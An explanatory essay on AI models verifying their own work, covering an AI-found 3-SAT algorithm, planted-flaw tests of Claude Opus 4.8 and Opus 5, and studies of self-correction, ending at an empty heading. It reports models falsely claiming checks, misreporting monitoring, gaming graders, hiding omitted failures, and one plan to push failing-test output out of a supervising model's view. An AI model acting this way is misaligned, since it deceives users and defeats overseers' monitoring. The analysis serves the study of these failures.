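The hypothesis is false. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows only like n × log log n / √(log n). The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any positive constant c. The algorithm also counts the solutions instead of only deciding whether one exists. It doesn't settle whether P equals NP or give anything new for other hard problems such as the travelling salesman problem.

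The factor shrinks extremely slowly. Leaving out constants and using logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.66 when there are 2¹⁰⁰ variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's details that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for it to do anything else. So nobody can test this algorithm by running it, the way a model can test a web page, and the only way to check that it is correct is to check the argument.

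OpenAI published a Lean proof with the paper. According to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound, with log log n squared. That is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider compared the formal statement with the intended result and found it correct. The mathematicians Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, which also help confirm the result because people can follow them without trusting anybody's formal definitions.

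#### How the models found it

Anthropic had found a similar algorithm separately. It says in the provenance statement of *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The result also has a Lean proof. The paper's web page labels human understanding of the text as "some parts".

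Anthropic doesn't say in the statement how many attempts the model made, so the 14 million tokens could cover one long investigation, hundreds of short ones, or only the attempt that worked. It also doesn't say whether the model could use Lean during the search or whether the formal proof came afterwards.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them. For this result the experts are Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, two of whom proposed the hypothesis it refutes.

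OpenAI has given more figures for an earlier release, on 6 October, of 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model had results on roughly 9% of them. By OpenAI's count, it had fully solved 63% of the 372. If the failures used as much computation as the successes, the average rises to about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per result.

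These figures limit how much of the success could come from running thousands of agents on one problem, but they don't show what a single agent did in its three hours. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the results come with the prompt and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. Outsiders can't use that material to count how often the model changed its plan or caught its own error.

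### What a new theorem shows about reasoning

When a model produces a new theorem with a Lean proof, neither a leaked answer nor a careful-sounding style can explain its success. Fitting the answer to the grader can't explain it either, unless the formal statement is wrong.

Knowledge remains a partial explanation for these results. The October paper on the Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and Anthropic's 3-SAT paper cites 92 works, some from 2026. A model that knows most of the published literature can try combinations that no single mathematician would think of. Fitting the pieces together correctly over many pages takes more than recall, but wide knowledge may reduce the amount of planning required.

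Repeated sampling is harder to exclude. If a full attempt at the 3-SAT problem takes at least 50,000 tokens, then 14 million tokens, assuming that figure covers everything, would allow at most 280 attempts. A model that succeeds on average once in 400 attempts would still have about an even chance of succeeding within 280. It would also need a reliable way to identify the one good proof.

It matters a lot whether Lean or the model caught the errors. If Lean rejected the bad attempts, the model could be a poor judge of its own work and still have produced the same published theorem. If the model rejected them itself, before any formal check, then it checks its own work far better than the 2025 models did on olympiad problems. Lean's error messages could also have guided the repairs one step at a time, in which case the checking was good but Lean did much of it. The published accounts of the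 3-SAT result fit all three possibilities.

Sampling alone can't explain these results. For an attempt at a 1,000-step proof to have even a 1-in-400 chance of containing no mistake, the model must get each step right about 99.4% of the time or repair its errors along the way. The models in the Tower of Hanoi experiments fell far short of that standard, even though they only had to follow a known procedure. The theorems are therefore strong evidence that some mixture of accurate steps and effective correction now works over very long arguments, but we can't tell from them how much each contributes.

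These results are weaker evidence about work that no program can check. OpenAI warned in the 6 October repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Four days after the release, when 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, Leech and colleagues counted 3 withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones. Seventeen problems among 372 results is a low number, and repairs are normal in research mathematics, but it is a minimum because reviewers had had only four days. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because the rules are explicit and any expert can in principle find the faulty line. No program like Lean can check a legal opinion or a business plan, and a model that depends on such a program during training or search may be much less careful without it.

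The roughly 3,600 problems without a result may be more informative about self-checking than the 372 with one. A model that wrote "I could not prove this" for nearly all of them would have assessed its own work accurately. If it instead submitted thousands of confident false proofs that people and programs had to sort out, it would have the same weakness as the 2025 models, despite its much greater mathematical ability.

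## Tests with planted flaws, and reports from real work

A tester can check whether a model notices mistakes by giving it work that contains a known one. Suppose a model has to report the average temperature from four sensors. Three sensors read 20, 21 and 22 degrees, but the fourth is broken, and the existing code records its missing value as 0. The code gives an average of 15.75 degrees, although the working sensors average 21.

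A careful model notices the zero, fixes the calculation and tells the user about the broken sensor. A less careful one might notice the zero and report 15.75 anyway, or report 21 without mentioning the sensor, so nobody replaces it. If the answer is just "15.75", the user can't tell whether the model missed the zero or noticed it and didn't say so. Anthropic thinks newer models increasingly notice such problems without mentioning them, and it treats this as a failure of alignment (the model isn't serving the user's interests) rather than of ability.

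### Four tests of Opus 4.8

Anthropic ran four tests of this kind before releasing Opus 4.8 in May 2026. The comparison models included Mythos Preview, a more capable model that only a few organisations could use at the time.

| What the model gets | What it should do | Skill | Opus 4.8 | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data with a few bad values | Handle them properly before reporting a result | Noticing and fixing | Never reported a false number | None had a perfect score |
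| The record of a coding job that partly failed | Mention the failures in a summary | Reporting | Left them out 3.7% of the time | Mythos Preview: 27.6% |
| Code that is easy to misread | Trace what it really does | Noticing | No wrong answers | Opus 4.7: 25% wrong |
| A question about an unfamiliar command-line tool | Admit that it doesn't know, or look it up | Noticing the limits of its knowledge | Near-perfect | Opus 4.7: more than ten times worse |

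In the data test, which resembles the sensor example, the model receives a small program or writes one itself, then has to report a statistic. The most common failure was to notice the questionable data handling and report the number anyway, which Opus 4.5 did especially often. Opus 4.8's perfect score covers only whether it reported false numbers. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives a second score for how consistently the models reported the errors: 94% for Opus 4.8, 83% for Mythos Preview and 74% for Opus 4.7.

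In the misleading-code test, one function silently caps a value that another function passes to it, so a program might pass in 500 but use 100. The model has to say which value the program uses, and can only be sure by following the value through several files. A model that guesses from the variable names will get it wrong.

In the command-line test, Anthropic asks the model for the exact command for a tool that didn't appear in its training data. In one version, the model can't look anything up and should admit it doesn't know. In the other, the user quotes a slightly wrong example from a teammate, and the model should check it with the tools provided instead of confirming it.

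The summary test mainly measures whether a model reports problems without being asked. Anthropic gives the model the record of a coding job, presented as the model's own work. Some of the program's tests may fail, a requested feature may be missing, or the record may include a design decision that nobody approved. The user then asks for a status report or a description of the change, sometimes adding that the model seems to have done a great job, but never asks whether anything went wrong.

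### The test behind "around four times"

Anthropic announced that Opus 4.8 was around four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its code pass without comment, but didn't name the test. ActuIA's *Claude Opus 4.8* points out that the figure comes from Anthropic's own alignment team and that outsiders can't rerun the test.

The source is almost certainly the summary test, because it is the only one of the four that measures whether a model fails to mention flaws in code. Anthropic also reports that the rate fell fivefold from Mythos Preview's and "almost as much" from Opus 4.7's, which fits a factor of four.

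The announcement refers to flaws in code that the model "has written", but Opus 4.8 hadn't produced the coding records in this test. Models tend to accept their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, as *Verification Mirage* found with medical images. The 3.7% may therefore understate how often Opus 4.8 does not report its own failures.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. A drop from 27.6% to 3.7% is a factor of about 7.5, but Anthropic calls it fivefold in two places. A fivefold drop would mean either starting from 18.5% to reach 3.7%, or starting from 27.6% and reaching about 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

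The 27.6% figure is the most likely error, though this is only an inference from the fourfold claim. That claim puts Opus 4.7 at about 15%, and a fourfold drop could be called "almost as much" as a fivefold one, but not as a 7.5-fold one. Anthropic revised the system card on 3 June, but the one correction it lists concerns a token limit in another test. An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, repeats both percentages without comment. Whichever number is wrong, Opus 4.8 left out failures at most about a fifth as often as Mythos Preview, by Anthropic's figures.

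### What the scores leave out

Anthropic calls these tests relatively simple "toy" evaluations. They are also short, whereas models are most likely to fail in this way late in long jobs. The company still considers the improvement on the summary test real, and believes the tests differ significantly from anything in the training data.

Another limitation, which Anthropic doesn't mention, is that every test case contains a flaw, so the tests measure a hit rate but not a false-alarm rate. Suppose a company gives the model 1,000 coding jobs and 50 end in a serious failure. At the hit rate from the summary test, the model would report 48 of the 50. If it also raised a false alarm on 10% of the 950 sound jobs, users would get 95 false warnings, about twice as many as real ones, and would probably stop reading them. Including some flawless jobs in the test would make it possible to measure the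 false-alarm rate.

A one-sided test can also reward the wrong trait. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic redesigned its test of thorough investigation. The model has to find out why a computing job is failing and can take a machine out of service. The evidence is confusing, but the machine is healthy, so the right choice is always to leave it alone. Opus 4.7 scored higher than the more capable Mythos 5, which Anthropic attributes to Opus 4.7's greater reluctance to act, not to better investigation. Opus 5 got every case right, but this does not by itself show that it investigated well, because a model that never acted would get the same score.

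*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds two doubts about Anthropic's alignment tests in general. One is that Claude models do much of the judging, so they may share assumptions with the model they judge. Anthropic tested for simple favouritism by telling Opus 4.8 that a piece of work came either from Claude or from another AI, and found no measurable difference in the scores. But that experiment can't detect the kinds of mistake that both the judge and the judged model overlook, because the judge will miss them whichever AI it is told did the work.

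The other doubt is that the model may behave better because it recognises a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising tests, Opus 4.8 left out important information somewhat more often. If models report more flaws when they recognise a test, planted-flaw scores overstate how often they will report flaws in real work.

### Failures in real research work

Anthropic also collected examples of Opus 4.8 falling short of a human researcher, drawn from problems people had flagged in about 5,600 sessions of internal work. It published five of these examples.

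In one case, an employee wanted the Claude app to show which language was selected for dictation. The model left the feature out of the screens for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on the grounds that they had no language setting, but it hadn't checked this. When the employee asked why Claude Code was missing, the model read the code and found that dictation there did use a language setting.

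In another session, a researcher asked which model had written a set of transcripts. Opus 4.8 correctly said Haiku 4.5, but its only evidence was one line in the documentation. The researcher doubted this and suggested sending another Claude instance to investigate. That instance couldn't confirm the answer and guessed Opus 4.7. After checking some side details, Opus 4.8 presented the guess as a fact and added, "I verified this myself". The check changed a right answer to a wrong one, as in the bottom row of the invented example with 780 right answers.

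In the longest failure, a user asked the model to watch several proposed code changes and fix any problems until the changes were ready. The model kept reporting that it was monitoring them, but the helpers it had started had stopped running or were looking at the wrong results. After a correction, it wrote itself a rule about proper monitoring, then broke the rule several times. About 1,400 turns after first pointing out a missed problem, the user asked whether the model was actually watching, and it replied that it wasn't.

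The remaining two examples are simpler. One user explained why a function couldn't solve a problem, and the model agreed but kept proposing that function. In a three-day session, another user wanted to run a scan to check the billing record the scan produced. The model overcame several obstacles to get the scan running, reported success and never looked at the billing record.

In the dictation and monitoring cases, the model was able to find the mistake but didn't do so until a user asked the right question. The misleading-code test can't detect this failure to check unprompted, because its instructions specify exactly what to find out.

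Anthropic concluded that the failures were "relatively similar in type and magnitude to previous models", given the size of the sample. That is hard to reconcile with a fourfold or tenfold improvement on the planted-flaw tests. Session length may explain part of the difference, since a model thousands of turns into a session has far more to keep track of than one with a short coding record. The five examples show that a model with near-perfect scores on short tests can still claim a check it never made. They don't give a failure rate, because Anthropic chose them to show that the model couldn't replace its researchers, and people can only flag the problems they notice.

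### Checking for a grader

A model that checks its work should ideally check it against what the user asked for, but reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader accepts. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand records from Opus 4.8's training and found that in roughly 0.1% of episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Sometimes it submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

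In one example from early in training, the task was to schedule a social media post for a shop, with a hashtag in the signature rather than the text. Although nobody had mentioned a grader, the model considered whether "the grader" would look for the signature in the stored post, and listed the checks it expected. In another, the user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier day, and didn't ask the user about the date.

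A model that reasons like this does plan and check. If the grader is accurate, its work will be as good as that of a model that tries to do the task well, so benchmark scores can't distinguish the two. Their work differs when the grader overlooks something. Anthropic found no clear cases of the final model openly reasoning this way, and reports that misleading claims about success declined overall. It still considers the trend concerning because it suggests that the model prioritized appearing to succeed over actually succeeding.

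During internal use of Opus 4.8, a second language model was used to stop it from finishing too early. The second model read the last 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's record and told it to continue if there were signs of failing tests. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind these messages and decided that the failures didn't reflect the quality of its solution. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to print enough clean output to push the old failures out of the second model's view. Opus 4.8 may have been right about its solution, but its plan would have worked just as well if it had been wrong. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare.

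Before publication, Anthropic had Mythos Preview compare a draft of this assessment with the company's internal discussions. The review noted that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model was gaming its training, and Anthropic agreed that it should ideally measure this better.

### Opus 5: stronger verification and unsupported answers

Anthropic advertised Opus 5 as much stronger at verifying its work, but the system card it published the same day complicates that claim. Anthropic had used Opus 4.8 to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of Opus 5's training. The clearest concerning pattern was that Opus 5 stated final answers with more confidence than its reasoning supported. Some answers also described reasoning or validation steps that the model hadn't carried out.

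The published example is a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its reasoning, the model couldn't make out the pattern, wrote that the usual answer to such puzzles is B, and chose B. In its answer to the user, it wrote that the diagonals must meet when the cube is folded and that only one option allows this. A reader who saw only the answer would wrongly think the model had done this analysis.

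Most of these cases involved mathematics. More rarely, the model gave a different answer from the one it had settled on. When asked to estimate how likely a program was to compile, it arrived at 0.85 several times, then answered 0.82 without explanation. In a programming task, it wrote "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust" and submitted its program without running it.

This doesn't contradict Opus 5's results on the planted-flaw tests. The model flagged the problem in every case of the data test and scored close to perfect on a revised command-line test, where it should read the documentation before running a command. Both tests give the model something to inspect, and the launch examples also mostly involve a browser, a test program or real data. The cube puzzle offered nothing to run or look up, and the model described a check instead of doing one. One possible explanation is that Opus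 5 became better at checks that use outside evidence but didn't improve as much at examining its own reasoning.

The evidence for this is thin. Anthropic reported "a surprising number" of cases but didn't say how often the pattern occurred or compare it with earlier models. The cases also come from training, so the finished model may behave differently. Anthropic didn't include the summary test in the Opus 5 card, so there is no Opus 5 figure to compare directly with the best-known one for Opus 4.8. In a broader audit of about 3,200 simulated sessions, Opus 5 did improve considerably at disclosing its own bad or lazy behaviour.

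Opus 5's answers to factual questions are also consistent with a more confident model. On the public part of AA-Omniscience, the test on which models can decline to answer, Anthropic found that Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate was 6% higher.

People who tried the model before release had related complaints. Internal users reported that it made overconfident claims, sometimes based on made-up data, and later retracted them dramatically. They also reported that it got stuck in loops, reconsidering its answer or repeating the same check, especially at higher effort. Some external users found that it performed worse at higher effort. Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the card and objected that the section on these reports understated internal measurements of retracted claims. It also noted that Opus 5 could pass on claims from other AI agents without verifying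 them, as Opus 4.8 did when it named the wrong model in the transcript case.

According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, developers should drop verification instructions written for earlier models because they make Opus 5 verify too much. This suggests that the model checks its work without being told to.

### Obstacles that GPT-6.2 didn't mention

OpenAI reported a similar weakness in November 2026, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. In two of its tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding tool, substantially reduce these omissions.

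The instructions helped, so the GPT-6.2 models had probably noticed many of the obstacles and left them out of their reports. A reminder to report obstacles can't help a model that hasn't noticed any, unless it also makes the model look harder. The instructions are part of the harness, so a customer who uses the same models with other software may not benefit from them.

Anthropic tests a related case in which the prompt asks the model to run code or read a file, but the model has no tools. The honest response is to say that it can't. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reads the results as showing that Opus 4.8 invented a result 5% of the time, compared with 11% for Opus 4.7. The improvement did not extend to prompts that referred to a missing attachment or an earlier conversation that never happened. Opus 4.8 was slightly worse on those, at 9% against 8%, a difference that could easily be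 chance.

### Quotations, case reports and monitoring

The launch page for Opus 5 includes 24 customer quotations. About five describe the model checking its own work, and none reports a failure. A genomics company told Anthropic that the model cross-checks its results using independent methods. Another customer described a monitoring agent that flagged a possible fault in a live service, tested its own assumption, found nothing wrong and corrected its notes. These accounts are specific enough to be believable, and they show that Opus 5 can catch and correct its own mistakes in real work, but not how often it does so or how often it misses errors it should have caught.

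In one customer's rough comparison, older models tended to jump ahead when handing over code and "get caught on our checks". A company with such checks could count how often each model fails them. That count would be better evidence than the quotation, because the same checks would apply to old and new models and nobody would choose the examples.

Anthropic's own showcase includes a more formal comparison. Opus 5 had to reconstruct a machine part from a drawing it had no direct way to view, so it wrote a program to extract the shapes from the image data. It succeeded repeatedly, but no competing model succeeded in five attempts. A model that succeeds 13% of the time will fail five times in a row about half the time, so the comparison can't show that the other models are unable to do the task. Anthropic also picked the task after seeing the results.

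Users' case reports have the opposite bias, because people write about errors that surprised them. In *Opus 4.6’s Simple Reasoning Errors in the Wild* (2026), a heavy user of Claude describes two such errors from a single week. In the first, the model compared two contracts between parties A and B. One contract gave A a fixed payment and no share of later revenue. The model wrote that A would bear all the risk of disappointing sales under that contract, when B would. In the second, the user had told the model to take A's side. The model correctly noticed that the draft put a liability on A that belonged to B, but warned that fixing this would hurt A, when it would help A.

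Both are plain faults of logic, and rereading the sentence with the parties' interests in mind would reveal them without a tool or further information. Anthropic's four tests deal with data, code and commands, so they contain nothing like these errors. The user had set up other AI agents to check quotations and completeness, but none to check logic, so we can't tell from the report whether a second look by the model would have helped. The report also gives no count of the conclusions that were right, and Opus 4.6 is now several versions old. Opus 4.6 attributed the first error to the text drifting towards whatever sounded consistent, and the second to a rule of thumb that any proposed change to a draft is a concession. The user quotes both explanations but rightly treats them as conjecture.

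Monitoring ordinary use avoids much of this selection. Anthropic runs automated monitors over its internal traffic, including some test sessions, whether or not anyone complained. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, Opus 5 seriously misrepresented how it had reached its answer. In the published case, the model subtracted 2,400 from 5,700 in an accounting question and got 3,300, which wasn't among the options. It guessed that the answer key said 3,600, chose that option, and deliberately left out the figure that would have exposed the mismatch.

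That rate can't be compared directly with the 3.7% from the summary test because the two have different denominators. Every case in the summary test contains a failure that the model should report, while most ordinary responses give the model nothing to hide. If only one response in 1,000 gave the model something to hide, a rate of 0.01% across all responses would mean that it gave a misleading answer in a tenth of those cases. The monitors are also likely to miss some cases. They could identify the accounting answer as misleading because the model had written down the subtraction that it later concealed. A model that guessed without writing anything down would leave no such evidence.

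## Whether written checks change the answer

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) tested whether language models could correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The models often failed, and sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. That result is now dated, because those models reviewed their work only when prompted. Reasoning models check their work unprompted. The full written reasoning of open models is also available, so researchers can find the candidate answers in it and see whether the checks between them changed the answer.

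### First answers and final answers

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *First Try Matters* for eight open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to 1,318 problems from five maths tests: MATH500, two years of AIME, the AMC (an easier contest from the same organisers) and OlympiadBench. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read every solution line by line and recorded each line that gave a candidate answer or was one trivial step away from one. For example, if the question asks for m + n, a line that ends with m = 17 and n = 21 gives the candidate answer 38. An automatic marker then graded the candidates. Four people reviewed 426 of them and agreed with about 94%.

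Kang and colleagues treated the text between one candidate answer and the next as a check. They called a check confirmatory if the answer stayed the same, right or wrong, and corrective if it changed from wrong to right. Over 90% of the checks were confirmatory, and for most models under 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. They concluded that checks seldom correct errors and that the first answer largely determines the result.

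The percentages of confirmatory and corrective checks are weak evidence for this. A model could get 90 of 100 questions right at first, then check every answer five times without making a mistake in any check. All 450 checks of the right answers would confirm them. For each of the ten wrong answers, the first check would correct it and the other four would confirm the correction. In total, 490 checks would be confirmatory and only 10 (2%) would be corrective, even though the model corrected every error.

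A more useful figure is the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects. The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of this share, shown here for Qwen3-8B. The repair figures are net of any right answers that the checks made wrong.

| Test | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers repaired (net) | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
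| MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% | 2,522 | 2,345 |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% | 7,492 | 3,326 |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% | 6,597 | 3,472 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% | 12,254 | 3,705 |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% | 10,723 | 3,676 |

The other models show a similar contrast, with net repairs across all eight ranging from 29% to 67% of wrong first answers on MATH500 and from −3% to 9% on AIME 2024. A plausible reason is that errors on easy problems are more often slips, which a second look can catch, while errors on hard ones come from a mistaken approach that the check repeats. Kang and colleagues found that models check more on easier problems and considered this a poor use of tokens, but the checks repaired the largest share of errors on those problems.

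These repair rates are uncertain. About 6% of the extracted candidates were faulty, and only 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's first answers on MATH500 were wrong, so some apparent repairs may be extraction errors. In another of the team's experiments, a small detector monitored Qwen3-8B's reasoning and stopped it at the first candidate answer. Average accuracy fell by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points that the later checks seemed to add. However, the loss on MATH500 was 3.0 points instead of the expected 5.2, and the loss on AIME 2024 was 4.2 points instead of the expected 0.4. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model too early on AIME 2024, the harder test, but the 2% in the table could also be too low.

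Stopping at the first answer saved 29.9% of the tokens. On MATH500, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, more than doubling the number of wrong answers. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm errors would do.

### Training on solutions with more checks

Models learn more from solutions full of checks, which is odd if later checks add so little. To investigate, Kang and colleagues took correct solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times and cut them off at six different points, after the first through the sixth candidate answer. The model that had written each solution then finished it so the text didn't end abruptly. This produced six training sets of 28 million tokens each, ranging from 6,754 questions in the set with the fewest checks to 3,405 in the set with the most.

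The team trained two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on these sets. With solutions from Qwen3-8B, training on six candidate answers instead of one raised accuracy by an average of 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and the checks after them added 0.3. With solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the later checks contributed more, 1.15 points out of 3.8.

Training the models on more examples of successful corrections didn't make them better at correcting wrong answers. The team varied the share of training problems whose solution included a corrective check, from none to all. The chance that a wrong candidate answer would be followed by a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no clear trend. After reinforcement learning, two other models improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points on their first answers, while their later checks gained only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

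Kang and colleagues suggest that solutions with many checks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem. This would resemble the result for very small transformers, some of which produced better steps after learning to recognise wrong ones, even with the checks switched off. But better checking before the first answer could also improve that answer. The models used about as many tokens to reach a first answer whichever set they had trained on, so they probably weren't checking more before it, though they may have been checking better.

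### Mistakes caught before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' method can't detect this early checking because it starts measuring at the first candidate answer. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote more than 10,000 tokens before giving that answer. If a model corrected three algebra mistakes in that text, the method would record only a correct first answer.

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked at individual steps instead. They divided 1,260 solutions from three reasoning models and two ordinary ones into about 248,000 steps, and had language models label what each step did and which earlier steps it relied on. The problems came from AIME 2024, the GPQA Diamond science test and a set of debate topics. On average, the reasoning models checked their intermediate work 19.1 times per solution and their final answer 6.1 times.

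When a check during the work ended in an explicit correction, the original steps were right 64% of the time and their replacements 84%. About 20% of the replacements contributed to a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the original steps. This is good evidence that some checks improve the reasoning, but it doesn't show how often checks succeed, because the figures leave out every check that found nothing, including those that missed an error.

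The 64% is surprisingly high for steps the models went on to correct. Given both percentages, at least 48% of the corrections must have replaced a step the judge considered right with another it also considered right. Either the models rewrote many sound steps or the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, missed errors the models had found. The models' comments on their own steps were a rough guide to whether those steps were right. Steps with favourable comments were right 78% of the time, and steps with negative comments 46% of the time.

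These results are compatible with Kang and colleagues' counts. Suppose a model makes a sign error, corrects it two lines later, reaches the right answer and confirms it three times. Lee and colleagues would count a successful correction, while Kang and colleagues would count three confirmatory checks and no corrective ones. The percentages also have different denominators, since Kang and colleagues report on all checks after the first answer and Lee and colleagues only on checks that led to a correction.

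In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label the checks of intermediate results in open models' maths solutions, and 85% to 95% of these checks only confirmed the earlier step. At that rate, the 19.1 checks per solution in *ReasoningFlow* would include roughly one to three corrections. But the rate varies with the sample. In a separate set of 10,000 checks that the team collected, about 30% found or corrected an error.

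Even a successful correction may have no effect on the answer. Lee and colleagues found that about 80% of wrong steps were never used in the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Only 14.4% of wrong steps led to a wrong final answer. A model could therefore correct many steps and gain very little accuracy.

### Repairs and damage in newer models

In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured both repairs and damage in eleven more recent models. They used 400 rebus puzzles, which represent a word or phrase through the shape, position or sound of characters in a picture. The table shows results for five of the models on the puzzles where the team could compare a first answer with a final one.

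| Model | First answer right | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers spoiled | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 22.8% | 5.9% | 58.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 11.8% | 5.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 31.6% | 9.9% | 4.3% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 42.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 10.5% | 3.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% |

All eleven models ended with more right answers than they started with, but none corrected even a quarter of its wrong first answers. MiniMax M3 changed right answers to wrong ones at almost three times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones. It still gained 2.3 points because nearly all of its first answers were wrong, as the condition for useful checking predicts.

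The results for the GPT and Claude models are less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 11.9% of its wrong first answers and Claude Opus 4.8 corrected 6.5%, but their recorded reasoning averaged only 105 and 310 characters per puzzle, a few sentences at most. These models probably did most of their reasoning where the team couldn't see it. The comparable puzzles may also not be typical, since Doubao 2.1 Pro's final answers were right on 86% of them but on only 41% of all 400.

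Guo and colleagues also examined solutions in which a model detected that its answer conflicted with the evidence. Depending on the model, between 33% and 67% of these solutions contained no effective revision afterwards. Models also found better interpretations and then dropped them. Doubao dropped 653 of the 1,084 improvements it found.

The earlier reasoning may be part of why models keep a wrong answer. When the team removed the reasoning that came before the conflict, models kept their wrong answer significantly less often, but the number of repairs rose only modestly. The drop fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that models tend to repeat the structure of a wrong draft. The small rise in repairs suggests that many models couldn't produce a better answer even without the earlier reasoning.

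### Adding a check

All these counts come from checks that the model made on its own. A model may check more when its solution is already going wrong, so comparing solutions that have many checks with those that have few would be misleading. An experimenter can avoid this by adding a check to every solution.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a sentence beginning "Wait, let me verify each step" to the end of a model's reasoning and had the model continue. They tried this on 40 questions from each of several tests. These are the largest effects they report.

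| Model | Test | Without the added check | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPQA Diamond | 0% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | GPQA Diamond | 10% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Logical deduction | 27.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PrOntoQA, a test of formal logic | 87.5% | 65% |

The gains on GPQA look implausibly large. Each question has four options, so someone guessing would get about 25% right and would have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting 40 in a row wrong. The first attempts probably often ended without an answer that the grader could read, in which case the second pass would have supplied a missing answer instead of correcting a mistake. The loss on PrOntoQA is harder to explain this way, since Llama went from 35 right answers to 26. Averaged over the tests, the added check raised Qwen's score by 20 points but Gemma 3 27B's by only 0.7.

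In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) ran a larger experiment with one small model, Qwen3-4B. In the second pass, the model had to carry out at least two checks suited to the problem, such as substituting the answer back, and keep its answer if they passed. In the selective version, a classifier decided which answers to check, based on the first attempt and information such as whether the model had run out of tokens. In the last row, the model had up to 8,192 tokens for a single attempt instead of 4,096.

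| Method | MATH500 accuracy | Average tokens | GSM8K accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.0% | 4,313 | 93.4% | 1,180 |
| Check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 93.4% | 2,932 |
| Check selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 94.5% | 1,335 |
| One longer attempt | 76.0% | 5,124 | 94.5% | 1,157 |

Checking every answer raised accuracy on MATH500 by 16.5 points, but 45.4% of the first attempts had hit the token limit. In many of these cases, the second pass finished an incomplete solution rather than correcting a mistake. Just telling the model to continue and revise its attempt raised accuracy to 72.0%, so the explicit checks account for at most a few points of the gain.

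On GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic questions, only 38 of the 1,319 first attempts ran out of tokens. A second pass gained about 14 right answers among those 38 but lost about 14 among the 1,281 completed attempts, so overall accuracy didn't change. Checking only selected answers kept the gains and avoided the losses.

A longer first attempt was as accurate as selective checking and used fewer tokens, so a separate second pass had no advantage over letting the model finish its work. This doesn't show that checking is useless, since the longer attempt can include its own checks. Dip and colleagues recommend choosing a good token limit first and adding selective checks only where a customer needs explicit verification or fewer spoiled answers.

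On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. Going by the published figures, the second pass corrected about 7.5% of the wrong answers and made about 7.8% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy fell even though these rates were nearly equal, because the model started with about three times as many right answers as wrong ones. As with recalled facts, the model has little new evidence to use when checking such answers.

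### Taking checks away

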